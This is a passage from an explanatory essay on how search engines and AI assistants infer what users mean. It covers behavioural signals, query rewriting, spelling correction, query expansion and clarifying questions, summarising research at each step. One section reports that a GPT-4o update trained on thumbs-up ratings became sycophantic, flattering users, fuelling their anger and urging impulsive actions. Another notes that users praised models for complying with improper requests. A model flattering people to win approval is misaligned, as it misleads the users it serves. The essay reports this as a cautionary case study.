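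All three researchers worked at Google and were guessing at strangers' needs, so the exact shares should be read with some caution. But even if the shares are off, a person who has found the exchange rate and a person who has given up on finding the taxi fare leave identical records. Lau and Horvitz had already interpreted a long gap after a query as a likely success, while Huang and Efthimiadis treated two searches in a row without a click as a failure. Both guesses are reasonable, but neither log could show whether they were right.

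Silence is even less informative with an assistant, because the answer is already on the screen and most people who are satisfied with it will probably stop typing.

### A fault that looked like an improvement

Users' behaviour can mislead even when it is added up across thousands of people. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a fault gave some users very poor results. The number of distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more advertisements because these looked relevant compared with the bad results.

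Bing's executives had long-term goals of raising its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so a manager who judged the experiment by the nearest available figures would have kept the fault. Kohavi and colleagues explained the conflict by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session is a burst of searching that ends with 30 minutes of inactivity. The design of an experiment fixes the number of users, so that number can't show which version is better. Kohavi and colleagues preferred sessions per user as the main measure, because satisfied people come back more often. They wanted queries per session to fall, but only if people were still completing their tasks, since people may also search less because they are giving up.

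Suppose somebody visits a search engine ten times a month and types two queries each time, for a total of 20. If worse results push them to 2.2 queries per visit, the total rises to 22, which looks like growth. If they then lose patience and visit only eight times, it drops to 17.6. A short experiment might catch only the first change. Bing later adopted a measure that weighs revenue against users' experience, including sessions per user, according to Kohavi, Tang and Xu in *Introduction and Motivation*.

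Judging an assistant by the number of messages people send leads to the same mistake. If someone has to explain three times that they meant the animal, the extra messages will count as engagement. Sessions per user is a better measure of a whole product, but it can't show whether the assistant misread a particular request.

### What people do when a conversation goes wrong

In a conversation, unlike in a query log, people often say what went wrong. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations on the Claude.ai website from 25 April to 9 May 2026. To protect privacy, Anthropic ran the analysis, using a model to label each conversation, and the researchers, at Stanford University, saw only figures for groups of similar conversations.

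One study defined friction as anything that hinders a user's progress towards their goal, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. The user alone caused 19.4% of these cases, nearly always by leaving something out of the request. The model alone caused 38.6%, mostly because it couldn't do what the person asked or because it made something up. In the remaining 42.0%, the user left something out and the model then misinterpreted the request.

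Underspecified requests contributed to friction in about 61% of the conversations that had any, or 30% of all conversations. The model also misinterpreted the underspecified request in about 21% of all conversations, the study's closest figure to a rate of visible misreadings.

The 49.7% is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition includes rounds of clarifying questions that end well. People also often interrupt each other to sort out misunderstandings. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which someone did this about once every 1.4 minutes.

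In about half of the conversations with friction, users tried to repair the problem directly, for example by correcting the model or supplying something it lacked. In 22.3% they reworded or resubmitted the request. Shao and colleagues called an outcome productive if the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning. By that standard, challenging the model's reasoning worked in 81.5% of cases, asking for simpler output in 80.3%, and correcting a factual error in 76.8%. Direct repairs as a whole worked in 61.8%. Rewording did less well, with 19.8% of cases ending unproductively even when the person changed only the language of the request. (The rest were not all successes, because some outcomes were mixed.)

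This is consistent with the search logs. A person who rewords a request shows that something was wrong, but the assistant still has to work out what. With an explicit correction such as "I meant the animal", the person also identifies the error and the intended meaning.

The figures don't show that people would do better by challenging the model instead of rewording their request. Somebody who can correct a factual error already knows the right answer, while somebody who rewords may not know why the first attempt failed. The labels may also overstate how often challenges succeed, because when a user wrongly objects and the model gives in, the transcript can look like a successful correction.

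The labels have had only light testing. The researchers compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations for each label, and adjusted the instructions until agreement rose from 56% to 100%. Agreement on the examples used for tuning is little evidence of accuracy on the other 249,834 conversations. The repair categories come from *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* by Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), who did test a model on separate conversations. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old, scored an F1 of 0.74 on repairs and 0.78 on reformulations, but the test contained only 10 repairs and 11 reformulations.

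### Training on approval

Many assistants also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, so training a model to earn more thumbs-up can seem sensible.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how training on user feedback can go wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. For an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It tried to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

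OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive figures, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings, so they may not be the only cause. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

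The Bing fault was easier to diagnose than the problem with the GPT-4o update, because Bing users were plainly working harder to get what they needed. Sessions per user works as a measure for search because people can usually tell when results are bad. Even that measure might not have exposed the GPT-4o problem, since users liked the update's responses and may return more often to an assistant that flatters them.

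Praise in ordinary conversation has similar faults. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined two public collections of chats with models that are now old. Users often complained in later messages but seldom praised anything. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers noticed users praising a model for not refusing an improper request. So praise is sometimes evidence that the model complied with a request it should have refused.

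Complaints contain more detail, such as a request to label the y-axis of a chart. Liu and colleagues used that detail to train a model, which helped on a set of short questions written for testing but not on longer, more complex ones.

### Which signals can an assistant trust?

A correction that names the intended reading is the best evidence of a misreading. If the user says "I meant the animal", the assistant should normally accept it, because the user knows best what they meant. If the user instead says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that is not evidence of a misreading, and the assistant should check the claim before agreeing, because users can be wrong about facts.

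A quick rewording is some evidence of a misreading, especially if it repeats most of the first request and adds a detail that the answer ignored. The assistant can compare the two versions to see what it missed, which is easier than interpreting a click. A follow-up on the same subject is weaker evidence, because people also follow up on good answers. Thanks, thumbs-up and long conversations are poor evidence that the assistant understood the request, though a sudden change in any of them might be worth a developer's attention.

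None of these signals appears when a person accepts a wrong answer. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 older conversations and found that in 79% of the AI's failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. They then replaced the old responses with ones from three current models. Failures became much rarer, but the great majority were still invisible. The original users never saw the new responses, so the second result is less direct evidence than the first.

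Two of the categories defined in *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) matter most here. In a "confidence trap", the AI states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. In a "walkaway", the user leaves without getting what they needed and without saying so. A system that learned only from complaints would treat both as successes. Shao and colleagues face the same limit because they count friction that shows up in the conversation. They also can't see whether a user copied out the answer and rewrote it, or started again in a new chat.

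Developers can find some of these failures by asking people who know the subject to review conversations that ended without complaint. This works for a wrong date or a faulty contract clause, but not always for a misreading. If the daughter gets an accurate list of dementia symptoms, she may thank the assistant and close the page, and a doctor who read the transcript would find nothing wrong.

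## When should a system rewrite what the person typed?

Search engines often change a query before searching, by correcting its spelling, adding related words, or replacing it with text from a language model. This can make a query work that would otherwise have failed, but it can also lead the engine to answer a different question from the one the person asked. If the engine hides a harmful change, the person can't tell why the results are poor.

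### Spelling correction

A dictionary is a poor guide to the spelling of queries because people search for so many names. A spell checker that relied on one would flag "amd processors", which is correct, and accept "golf war", which probably means the Gulf War. Cucerzan and Brill (2004), in *Spelling correction as an iterative process that exploits the collective knowledge*, relied mainly on query logs instead. Correct spellings are usually more common than misspellings, and small mistakes are more common than large ones. In one log, "albert einstein" appeared 4,834 times, "albert einstien" 525 times and "albert einstine" 149 times.

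Frequency alone isn't enough, since "britny spears" was a more popular query than "bayesian nets". The usual approach is to look only at candidates that resemble the query and choose the one with the highest value of

P(t) × P(s|t)

If s is what the person typed and t is a candidate correction, then P(t) is how often people search for t, and P(s|t) is how likely someone who meant t would be to type s. Cucerzan and Brill approximated P(s|t) by weighing the letter changes needed to turn one into the other.

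The program then repeats the process on its own output. It turns "anol scwartegger" into "arnold schwartnegger", then "arnold schwarznegger", then "arnold schwarzenegger", and stops because no similar query is more likely. Each step is small enough to be plausible, although the first and last versions differ a lot. Repeated changes can also turn a short query into an unrelated one, so the program never changes two neighbouring dictionary words in the same step. Without that rule, "log wood" could become "dog food".

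Cucerzan and Brill tested their spelling-correction program on 1,044 queries. Two people had judged 864 of these to be valid and supplied corrections for the other 180. The program found the right correction for 67% of the misspelled queries, or about 121, but also proposed changes to 131 of the valid ones. Cucerzan and Brill accepted these unneeded changes because they were designing the program to make suggestions, and someone who searches for "cowboy robes" can ignore a suggestion of "cowboy ropes". If an engine had applied every change automatically, it would have altered more valid queries than it fixed misspelled ones.

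Google now makes some of these changes automatically. In an example from Peter Norvig's *How to Write a Spelling Corrector* (2007), a search for "speling" produces the message "Showing results for: spelling". With a "Did you mean" link, a person who mistyped has to click once. Automatic replacement saves that click, but anyone who typed correctly has to notice the change and undo it. If undoing it is four times as much trouble as clicking a suggestion, replacement is worthwhile only when the correction is more than 80% likely to be right, which is clearly true for "speling" but not for "cowboy robes".

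### Expansion and Rocchio's formula

A correctly spelled query can still use different words from the pages that would answer it. Cummins (2017), in *Lecture 7*, gives the example of "plane fuel", which misses pages that say "aircraft" or "jet" if the engine matches words exactly. Query expansion adds related words to the query so that it can match those pages.

One source of such words is relevance feedback, in which the person marks some results as relevant or irrelevant. Rocchio's formula, which Stanford NLP's *The Rocchio (1971) algorithm* explains, treats the query and each document as a list of word weights. It moves the query towards the average relevant document and away from the average irrelevant one:

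q_new = α q₀ + β × (average of relevant documents) − γ × (average of irrelevant documents)

The original query is q₀, and α, β and γ set how much each part counts. Reasonable values are 1, 0.75 and 0.15, because positive feedback is much more useful than negative. If a word's weight falls below zero, the program sets it to zero.

Suppose someone searches for "jaguar", meaning the animal, and marks two pages as relevant and one page about the car as irrelevant. The numbers for the pages are word counts.

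| | jaguar | rainforest | prey | engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First relevant page | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second relevant page | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Irrelevant page | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| New query | 2.2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The new weight for "jaguar" is 1 + 0.75 × 2 − 0.15 × 2 = 2.2. The weight for "engine" would be −0.6, so it becomes 0.

To score a page, the engine multiplies each word's count by its weight in the query and adds the results. The original query gave all three pages a score of 2. The new query gives each animal page 5.9 and the car page 4.4. A page that mentions "rainforest" and "prey" once each but calls the animal only by its Latin name rises from 0 to 1.5, so the engine can now find it.

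### Pseudo-relevance feedback and query drift

Most people don't mark which results are relevant, so pseudo-relevance feedback assumes that the top results are and adds words from them to the query. This works well when the first search was roughly right.

If the top result for "jaguar" is the car page, the same formula gives "jaguar" a weight of 2.5 and "engine" a weight of 3. The car page now scores 17 and the animal pages score 5 each, although all three started with the same score. When added words pull the search away from what the person wanted, researchers call it query drift. The engine cannot detect the drift, because its new results fit its initial assumption.

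Collins-Thompson (2009), in *Reducing the Risk of Query Expansion via Robust Constrained Optimization*, measured the gains and losses from query expansion on 700 queries from six test collections. The standard method he used took 20 words from the top 50 documents and raised average precision, a ranking score, by an average of 14.4% across the collections.

That average includes many queries that expansion made worse, and the people who typed them don't benefit from gains on other queries. On a collection of web pages called wt10g, the average score rose by 5.2% even though expansion hurt slightly more queries than it helped, because a few large gains outweighed many losses. On a larger web collection, the average score rose by 6.5%, but the queries helped outnumbered those hurt by only 9% of the total.

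Collins-Thompson then added limits to the method. His version gives the original words a high minimum weight, treats added words more cautiously when their value is uncertain, and can leave a query unexpanded. On wt10g, the average gain rose to 14.0%, and the share of queries helped now exceeded the share hurt by 27 percentage points. Across the six collections, his version lost between 21% and 77% fewer relevant documents from the top 20 than the standard method. Much of the harm from expansion could therefore be avoided without giving up the average gain.

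### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can add words to a query from what it learned in training, without relying on the results of a first search. In two such methods, HyDE and query2doc, the model writes an imaginary answer, and the engine uses it to search for real ones.

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, introduced HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings. It asks a model to write one or more passages that answer the query. A second program, an encoder, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. HyDE averages the vectors, optionally including the query's own:

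v = [f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1)

HyDE has a language model write passages that answer the query, then uses an encoder to turn the passages and the query into vectors. It averages these vectors and returns the real documents whose vectors are most similar to the average. The generated passages may contain false details, but Gao and colleagues expected the encoder to filter most of them out. On a set of web queries from 2019, HyDE raised the score for the first ten results from 44.5 to 61.3 out of 100, compared with using the same encoder on the query alone.

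The averaging step assumes the query has one meaning, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If half the passages for "jaguar" describe the car and half the animal, their average may represent neither meaning well.

In *Query2doc*, Wang, Yang and Wei (2023) added the generated passage to the person's original query. When the engine matched words, they repeated the query five times so that the much longer passage wouldn't outweigh it. On the same 2019 queries, the original query scored 51.2, the passage alone 48.7, and the two together 66.2. The passage added useful vocabulary but was a poor substitute for the query.

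Current AI search tools often split one question into many searches, and each search may find pages that the others miss. Google calls this "query fan-out" in its AI Mode. For example, a question about whether bladder tablets can cause confusion might become separate searches for the drug's side effects, its interactions with other medicines, and other causes of confusion.

Searching with more rewrites also creates more chances to drift from the original query. V, Rathee and Anand (2026), in *When More Reformulations Hurt*, tested a method that generates a growing number of rewrites of one query. The share of relevant documents it found rose at first, then fell as weaker rewrites filled the pool with irrelevant pages. Their remedy uses a stronger model to judge a limited number of the documents against the original query, then gives more weight to rewrites that find good documents and less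 to the others. With this check, extra rewrites kept improving the results.

### Do rewrites keep the intent?

Telling a model to preserve intent doesn't guarantee that it will. Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, asked a small model, Ministral 8B, to make queries clearer and add context while "preserving the original intent", then replaced the originals with the rewrites. Results improved by 5.1% on average for 50 queries about COVID-19, didn't change significantly for 300 scientific claims, and worsened by 9.0% for 648 questions about finance. In one of the finance tests, results got worse for 35% of questions and better for 19%.

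Some of the failed rewrites changed the meaning of the query. A personal finance question about how "taking over payments" works became one about e-commerce platforms, and "Tax: 1099 paper form" became a query about one version of the form. Other rewrites kept the meaning but still failed. The best page for a question about doing your "homework" on stocks used that word, and the engine lost the page when the model wrote "independent research" instead. So the 9% drop measures damage to search results, and the rate of misreadings may be much lower.

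Rewriting improved results for the COVID queries because the model replaced varied names with the one most papers used, for example changing "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19". Rewriting helps when it brings a query closer to the vocabulary of the right pages, but an engine can't be sure of that before it has found them. Kotte trained a program to predict which rewrites would do harm, and even gave it information from the correct answers. Letting it choose between the original and the rewrite was not reliably better than never rewriting. But instructing the model to keep technical terms and add no constraints reduced the share of finance questions harmed from 35% to 24%.

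Ambiguous queries carry a different risk. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* that expansion tended to favour the most popular meaning. In one test on web queries with at least four known subtopics, adding keywords improved the first ten results by 11 points out of 100 but cut the share of relevant pages in the first hundred by 17 points. Results improved for some meanings but covered the others less well. The study used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, which are now old. Newer models have more information about rare subjects, but the word "jaguar" alone still doesn't show that someone wants a less popular meaning.

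The most direct recent test of intent comes from WeChat's short-video search, which handles over 100 million queries a day. In *WeFair*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) separate two errors that are easy to confuse. They call it hallucination when a rewrite adds something that neither the query nor the person's history supports, and intent drift when it adds something that the history supports but the person doesn't want now. In their example, the system turns "crepe cake" into a search for recipes when the person wants to watch people eating it.

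An assistant with memory would make the second error if it mentioned the father when the daughter only wanted a list of symptoms for a quiz.

Ren and colleagues trained a small model either to rewrite a query or to leave it alone. On queries that needed rewriting, 5.4% of its attempts drifted, against 16.5% for an earlier rewriter of the same size. Gemini 3.1 Pro drifted less, at 4.2%, but produced a suitable rewrite for only 70% of the queries, while the small model did so for 84%. The small model did worse on queries that needed no change, leaving only 53% of them alone.

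The training stages help explain the drift. Training on which videos people went on to watch slightly improved the rewrites but made the model even less likely to leave a query unchanged. Engaging videos aren't always the ones a person was looking for. The largest improvement came from a final stage that rewarded the model only for exactly matching the person's own later rewording or for correctly keeping the query.

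In a 10-day trial with live users, the new system increased clicks by 3.0% and reduced users' rewording of their queries by 2.4% compared with the earlier rewriter. The trial doesn't show how users would have fared with no rewriting. The system ranks videos by their relevance to both the original query and the rewrite, or to the original alone when the model predicts that no rewrite is needed. It still sometimes failed. One person looking for a particular city's education account typed "education account". The rewrite added "bureau" but not the city, and the account disappeared from the first six results.

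### Should people see the rewrite?

Tay (2026), in *When AI Search Makes Up the Query Input*, noticed that academic search products such as Web of Science Smart Search show the keyword query their AI has written, but not what they do when searching by meaning. He then got an accidental look inside one new system. Given a question like "Can Google Scholar be used alone for systematic reviews?", it might search with a passage stating that Google Scholar is not sufficient.

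People who saw that passage might reasonably think the tool had answered before searching, which is a fair reason not to show it to everyone. Tay joked that vendors hide such text to conceal their hallucinations, but he doesn't think the hallucinations are necessarily a problem, since even an inaccurate passage can help find the right papers. But a passage that asserts one answer could also skew the search towards papers that agree with it, and a researcher who can't see the passage can't check for this.

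Keyword queries are easier to show because people can read, correct and rerun them. In *Supporting Interactive Information Retrieval Through Relevance Feedback*, Koenemann (1996) tested whether showing them helps, with 64 novices searching newspaper articles. Some had no relevance feedback. The others marked relevant articles, and the program either added words to their queries invisibly, displayed the words it had added, or let people edit the list.

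*Studies of User Interaction with Relevance Feedback Systems*, in Modern Information Retrieval, reports that people did best when they could edit the words the system added to their queries. They needed an average of 5.8 rounds of searching, compared with 7.7 for people who couldn't see the added words, 8.2 for people whose queries weren't expanded, and 8.8 for people who could see the added words but not change them. Seeing the words without being able to change them didn't save people any work, though their results were no worse than those of people without expansion. The groups were small and the system is now very old, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between seeing the words and being able to change them.

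### What an assistant should do

The evidence is strongest for keeping the original wording, which helped in query2doc, in the tests by V and colleagues, and in Collins-Thompson's version of expansion. These results apply directly when an assistant searches the web. The assistant should search with the person's own words as well as its rewrites, and judge the pages against the original question.

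These search-engine practices apply only partly when an assistant writes an answer or carries out a task. A search engine can merge the results of two queries, but an assistant can't make a letter both shorter and longer. It can still keep the original request and check its draft against that request before replying. If it passes the work to another agent, it should include the person's own words as well as its summary.

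A system should sometimes depart from the original wording, because people change their minds. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested agents on conversations in which users replaced or withdrew earlier requirements. Keeping an explicit record of the requirements still in force raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. This kind of rewriting is useful, although the agents still missed more than half of the possible score. The record was for the agent's use, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would benefit from seeing it.

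There is much less evidence for telling people how their request was interpreted, so the advice here rests more on judgement. An assistant should briefly state an assumption, like the earlier one about quiet holiday places, when the person might reject it and the answer would then change. It usually needn't list every search it ran, but people who need to check those searches, such as researchers, should be able to open them.

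Koenemann's result suggests that when an assistant states its interpretation, the person should be able to change it easily. In a conversation, they can do this with a short reply, provided the assistant then redoes the affected parts without making them repeat the rest. An assistant that edits a document should also keep the earlier version. When an assistant sends an email, stating its interpretation is useful only before the message goes out.

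## When have clarifying questions helped people who search?

When a system can't tell what a request means, it can ask. Librarians have always done this, but until about 2020 search engines could do it for only a few kinds of query, because nobody had a good way to generate sensible questions for the rest. Experiments suggest that a good clarifying question can greatly improve a search. But most of the questions search engines have asked got little response, and a poor question can be worse than none.

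### How much one question could improve a search

Aliannejadi, Crestani and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, measured how much a single question could help. To do this without live users, they needed a reply ready for every question a program might ask. They built a collection, Qulac, from 198 queries used in TREC's Web Track between 2009 and 2012. Of these, 141 were underspecified and 57 were ambiguous. The subtopics TREC had already listed for them gave Qulac 762 separate information needs.

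Crowd workers playing the part of an assistant looked through three pages of search results for a query, tried the engine's autocomplete suggestions if the results didn't help, and wrote six questions that might reveal what a person wanted. Two experts removed invalid and duplicate questions and wrote extra ones for any need not yet covered. Workers in another group each saw a query, one of the needs behind it and a single question, and answered as if that need were their own. This produced 2,639 questions and 10,277 question-answer pairs.

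A program can "ask" any of the questions, look up the recorded reply, and search again with the words of the query, the question and the reply. The simplest measure of success is P@1, the share of searches whose first result is relevant to what the person wanted.

| Question | P@1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | |
| The worst available | 0.145 | −21% |
| Chosen by a simple rule | 0.255 | +38% |
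| Chosen by a trained model | 0.266 | +45% |
| The best available | 0.382 | +107% |

Aliannejadi and colleagues found the best and worst questions by trying every available question with its reply. A real system has to choose a question before it knows the reply, so the best questions' score of 0.382 is a ceiling. Their trained model achieved about two fifths of the possible gain. A simple rule that picked the question whose search looked most likely to succeed did nearly as well.

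The best question therefore roughly doubled P@1. Aliannejadi and colleagues report a larger improvement of "over 170%" in their abstract. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a rise from 0.193 to 0.499, or 158%, and a rise of 173% on a related score, so the abstract may pair the second percentage with the wrong score. They don't explain why these figures differ from those in the table.

The worst questions hurt the results because the program added a question's words to the search whatever the person answered. For example, it asked someone looking for Alexian Brothers hospitals whether they wanted a schedule of classes or events. They said no, and the results got worse. When the trained model chose the questions, results improved for 45% of the information needs and worsened for 19%.

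Some of these failures would be unlikely today. One person who had typed "dog heat" explained that they wanted to know what happens when a dog is too hot. The results then got much worse, probably because the relevant pages used other words, such as "excessive heat". A current language model would easily interpret that reply and could also handle a "no", but a question about class schedules would still have wasted the person's time.

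Qulac probably makes asking clarifying questions look easier than it is, because its workers were paid to reply and could each consult a written description of the information need. People who can't specify what they need, as Belkin and colleagues described, may also be unable to answer questions about it. *CoSearcher*, a study that simulates users, also warns that future users may be less cooperative or less patient than experiment participants.

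### Which questions people answered on Bing

By then, Microsoft had begun showing clarifying questions on Bing. Each question appeared between the search box and the results, with up to five answers, and clicking an answer started a new search. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020), Zamani, Mitra and colleagues analysed 74.6 million displays of these questions, covering 5.5 million different queries. The data contain no navigational queries because Bing didn't show clarifying questions for them.

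The researchers reported click rates relative to the average for all the questions, which they set at 1.

| Query | Relative click rate |
|---|---|
| Underspecified | 1.52 |
| Ambiguous | 0.70 |
| Phrased as a question | 1.58 |
| Not phrased as a question | 0.96 |

People were more than twice as likely to click when their query was underspecified as when it was ambiguous. This is surprising, because an ambiguous word like "jaguar" is the textbook case for asking. It also seems to contradict Qulac, where Aliannejadi and colleagues found that the best question helped ambiguous queries more. It raised reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, by 0.39 for ambiguous queries and 0.29 for underspecified ones.

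Zamani and colleagues suggest that one meaning of an ambiguous query often dominates. The top results usually cover that meaning, so most people skip the question. Clicks on the answers support this, because the first answer led the second by much more when the query was ambiguous. Clicks for "bank" in Microsoft's 2006 log followed the same pattern.

A clarifying question can still be useful when one answer dominates. When Bing asked "What version of Windows are you looking for?", "Windows 10" got over ten times as many clicks as any other version, yet the question was popular. Zamani and colleagues think people had assumed their own version was obvious and noticed only after searching that they hadn't specified it.

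Qulac's results and Bing's click data are mostly compatible, because a clarifying question can be unnecessary for most people who type an ambiguous query and still be very valuable to the few who need it. Suppose 90% of people who type a query want one meaning, 10% want another, and the engine puts the popular meaning first. A question can then help only the 10%. Qulac gives every meaning equal weight, so it would treat this query as if half the searchers needed help. Qulac also measures how much a reply improves the results, whereas Bing's clicks measure how many people reply.

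The kind of question mattered even more than the kind of query. General questions such as "What would you like to know about X?" were common, but people clicked far more often on specific ones, such as "Who are you shopping for?" and "What are you trying to do?" The difference in clicks between kinds of question was as large as 500%.

This fits Taylor's emphasis on asking why people need something. The daughter who typed "list the symptoms of dementia" has already said what she wants to know, so a general question would only make her repeat herself. If the engine asked whether she was worried about someone, she would have a reason to mention her father.

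But the comparison doesn't prove that better wording causes more clicks, because Bing asked different questions about different queries. "Who are you shopping for?" makes sense only when someone seems to be buying a present, and people buying presents may be unusually glad of help narrowing down the choice.

### How rare were the clicks?

Zamani and colleagues didn't publish the average click rate, so their table shows which questions people clicked on more often but not how often they clicked. A relative rate of 1.52 could mean that 15.2% of people clicked when the average was 10%, or that 1.52% clicked when the average was 1%.

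Another Microsoft dataset, *MIMICS* (Zamani, Quispe and colleagues, 2020), gives a rough idea of how many clarifying questions get clicks. It includes a sample of 414,362 queries that people sent to Bing in September 2019, each paired with one question that Bing displayed at least ten times. Only 71,188 of the questions, or 17%, received any clicks. The researchers chose the sample for variety and warn that it doesn't represent Bing's overall click rate.

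Most of the prompts in the sample weren't really questions, either. About 95% read "select one to refine your search", and these averaged 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means nobody clicked. "What are you trying to do?" averaged 3.4, though Bing showed it for only 188 of the queries. So the 17% figure partly reflects a bland prompt, and better questions might have drawn more clicks.

### Were the people who answered better off?

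People can click on a clarifying question without being helped by it, so Zamani and colleagues looked for signs of dissatisfaction, such as returning quickly from a result or typing a similar query within about five minutes. These signs were 16.6% less common in sessions where people used the clarifying question than on Bing as a whole.

The researchers call this only a rough indication, because Bing asked no question about many queries, and those queries may have been harder or easier. The comparison also has a selection problem, because people who clicked had seen an answer that matched what they wanted, while people who saw nothing suitable ignored the question and were counted in the comparison group. A randomised experiment would be more convincing, but Zamani and colleagues explain that it would be hard to interpret, since clicking an answer creates a new query and a new page of results.

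Zamani and colleagues also had trained annotators judge the questions for 2,000 queries. The annotators rated 89% of the results pages behind the answers as good, so people who found their meaning among the options usually reached a useful page. But they rated only 6.4% of the questions and answer sets as good overall, and 86.5% as fair. The researchers explain that the annotators could usually think of something a person might want that the options didn't cover. A missing option does little harm on a results page, because people can scroll down or type a new query.

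In 7.3% of the cases where people used a clarifying question, they clicked more than one answer. Zamani and colleagues think many of these people were exploring a subject. If so, the question served more as a list of topics to browse than as a way to find out which single thing they meant.

### What a poor question costs

In laboratory studies, researchers can compare good and bad questions more directly because they decide who sees which. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), a large user study, found that good questions improved people's satisfaction and their success in finding relevant information. Poor and middling questions did harm, and the researchers concluded that it may be better to ask nothing than to ask one of these. People's willingness to use a question also depended on how good the search results were and how difficult the task seemed.

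*Asking Clarifying Questions*, a follow-up by an overlapping team (Zou, Sun and colleagues), tested what happens when people see several questions in one search. The researchers recruited 89 people online, who completed 241 search sessions on a page that imitated Bing. One of the four tasks was to research a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. Two experts wrote the questions, 23 people rated them in a pilot study, and the researchers kept only those on which the experts and the pilot users agreed.

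| Quality | Question for the Bellevue task | Share of displays that people clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | "What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York?" | 26% |
| Middling | "Do you need information about Bellevue in Nebraska?" | 66% |
| Good | "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" | 63% |

The percentages cover all four tasks. The middling question about Bellevue starts with a wrong guess, but it can still lead to the right place because one of the answers it offers is "No, Bellevue in Washington." People clicked middling questions about as often as good ones. If middling questions do harm, as the earlier study found, an engine that chose questions by click rate wouldn't detect the harm.

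Some participants searched without clarifying questions. The others saw a new question after each query, with questions of varying quality shown in random order. At the end, everyone rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| Questions during the session | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| None | 3.33 |
| A poor one, later another poor one | 2.97 |
| A poor one, later a good one | 3.04 |
| A good one, later a poor one | 3.28 |
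| A good one, later another good one | 3.33 |

A good question did little to undo the effect of an earlier poor one. Zou and colleagues suggest that a bad first impression may last, or that a misleading question may make the person's next query worse. People also spent an average of 18 seconds on the results beside a good question if the previous question had been poor, compared with 31 seconds if it had been good.

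Even people who were repeatedly asked good questions were only as satisfied with their search as people who were asked none. But on a separate item about helpfulness, 65% of them answered positively, compared with 25% of those who were asked no questions, so people seem to have found good questions useful.

The satisfaction figures are less precise than they look. Individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and one long session could count in several rows of the table. A session also needed at least two searches to count in any row with questions, while people who got no questions averaged only 1.8 searches. The sessions with questions were therefore longer partly by definition, and they may have included more people who were struggling. This makes the comparison between questions and no questions weaker than the comparison between good and poor questions.

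### Can anyone tell which questions are good?

Asking only good clarifying questions requires a way to identify them. Researchers often pay people to rate questions, while search companies tend to count clicks. *MIMICS-Duo* (Tavakoli, Trippas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the two methods agree. Crowd workers rated 1,034 questions that Bing had tried on its users, covering 306 queries with at least three different questions each.

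A question's quality rating had almost no relationship to how often people clicked it, with a correlation of −0.03. About three quarters of the questions were rated good or very good, whether people clicked them often or never.

The MIMICS data show a similar mismatch, with people clicking more as queries grew from one word to five, while annotators thought the questions got worse. Clicks also depend on the layout. When Zamani and colleagues compared versions of a question with two neighbouring answers swapped, they found people tended to favour answers with longer text and those further to the left.

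The near-zero correlation mixes questions about different queries, so it doesn't show that human ratings are worthless. A mediocre question may get more clicks when the results are bad than an excellent one gets when the first result already has what everybody wanted. Comparing questions about the same query is fairer. Tavakoli and colleagues did this in another part of their study, where they showed workers all of a query's questions side by side. Among queries without a tie for first place, the workers' favourite was also the most-clicked question 38% of the time, compared with 31% for a random choice.

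The same researchers reached a more positive conclusion in a later paper, *Online and Offline Evaluation in Search Clarification*, which reports that human ratings and clicks do correspond when the aim is to find the most popular question for a given query. A GPT model given the ratings as input did even better. This strengthens the case for using raters to choose between questions, but raters still can't predict how many people will want to be asked one.

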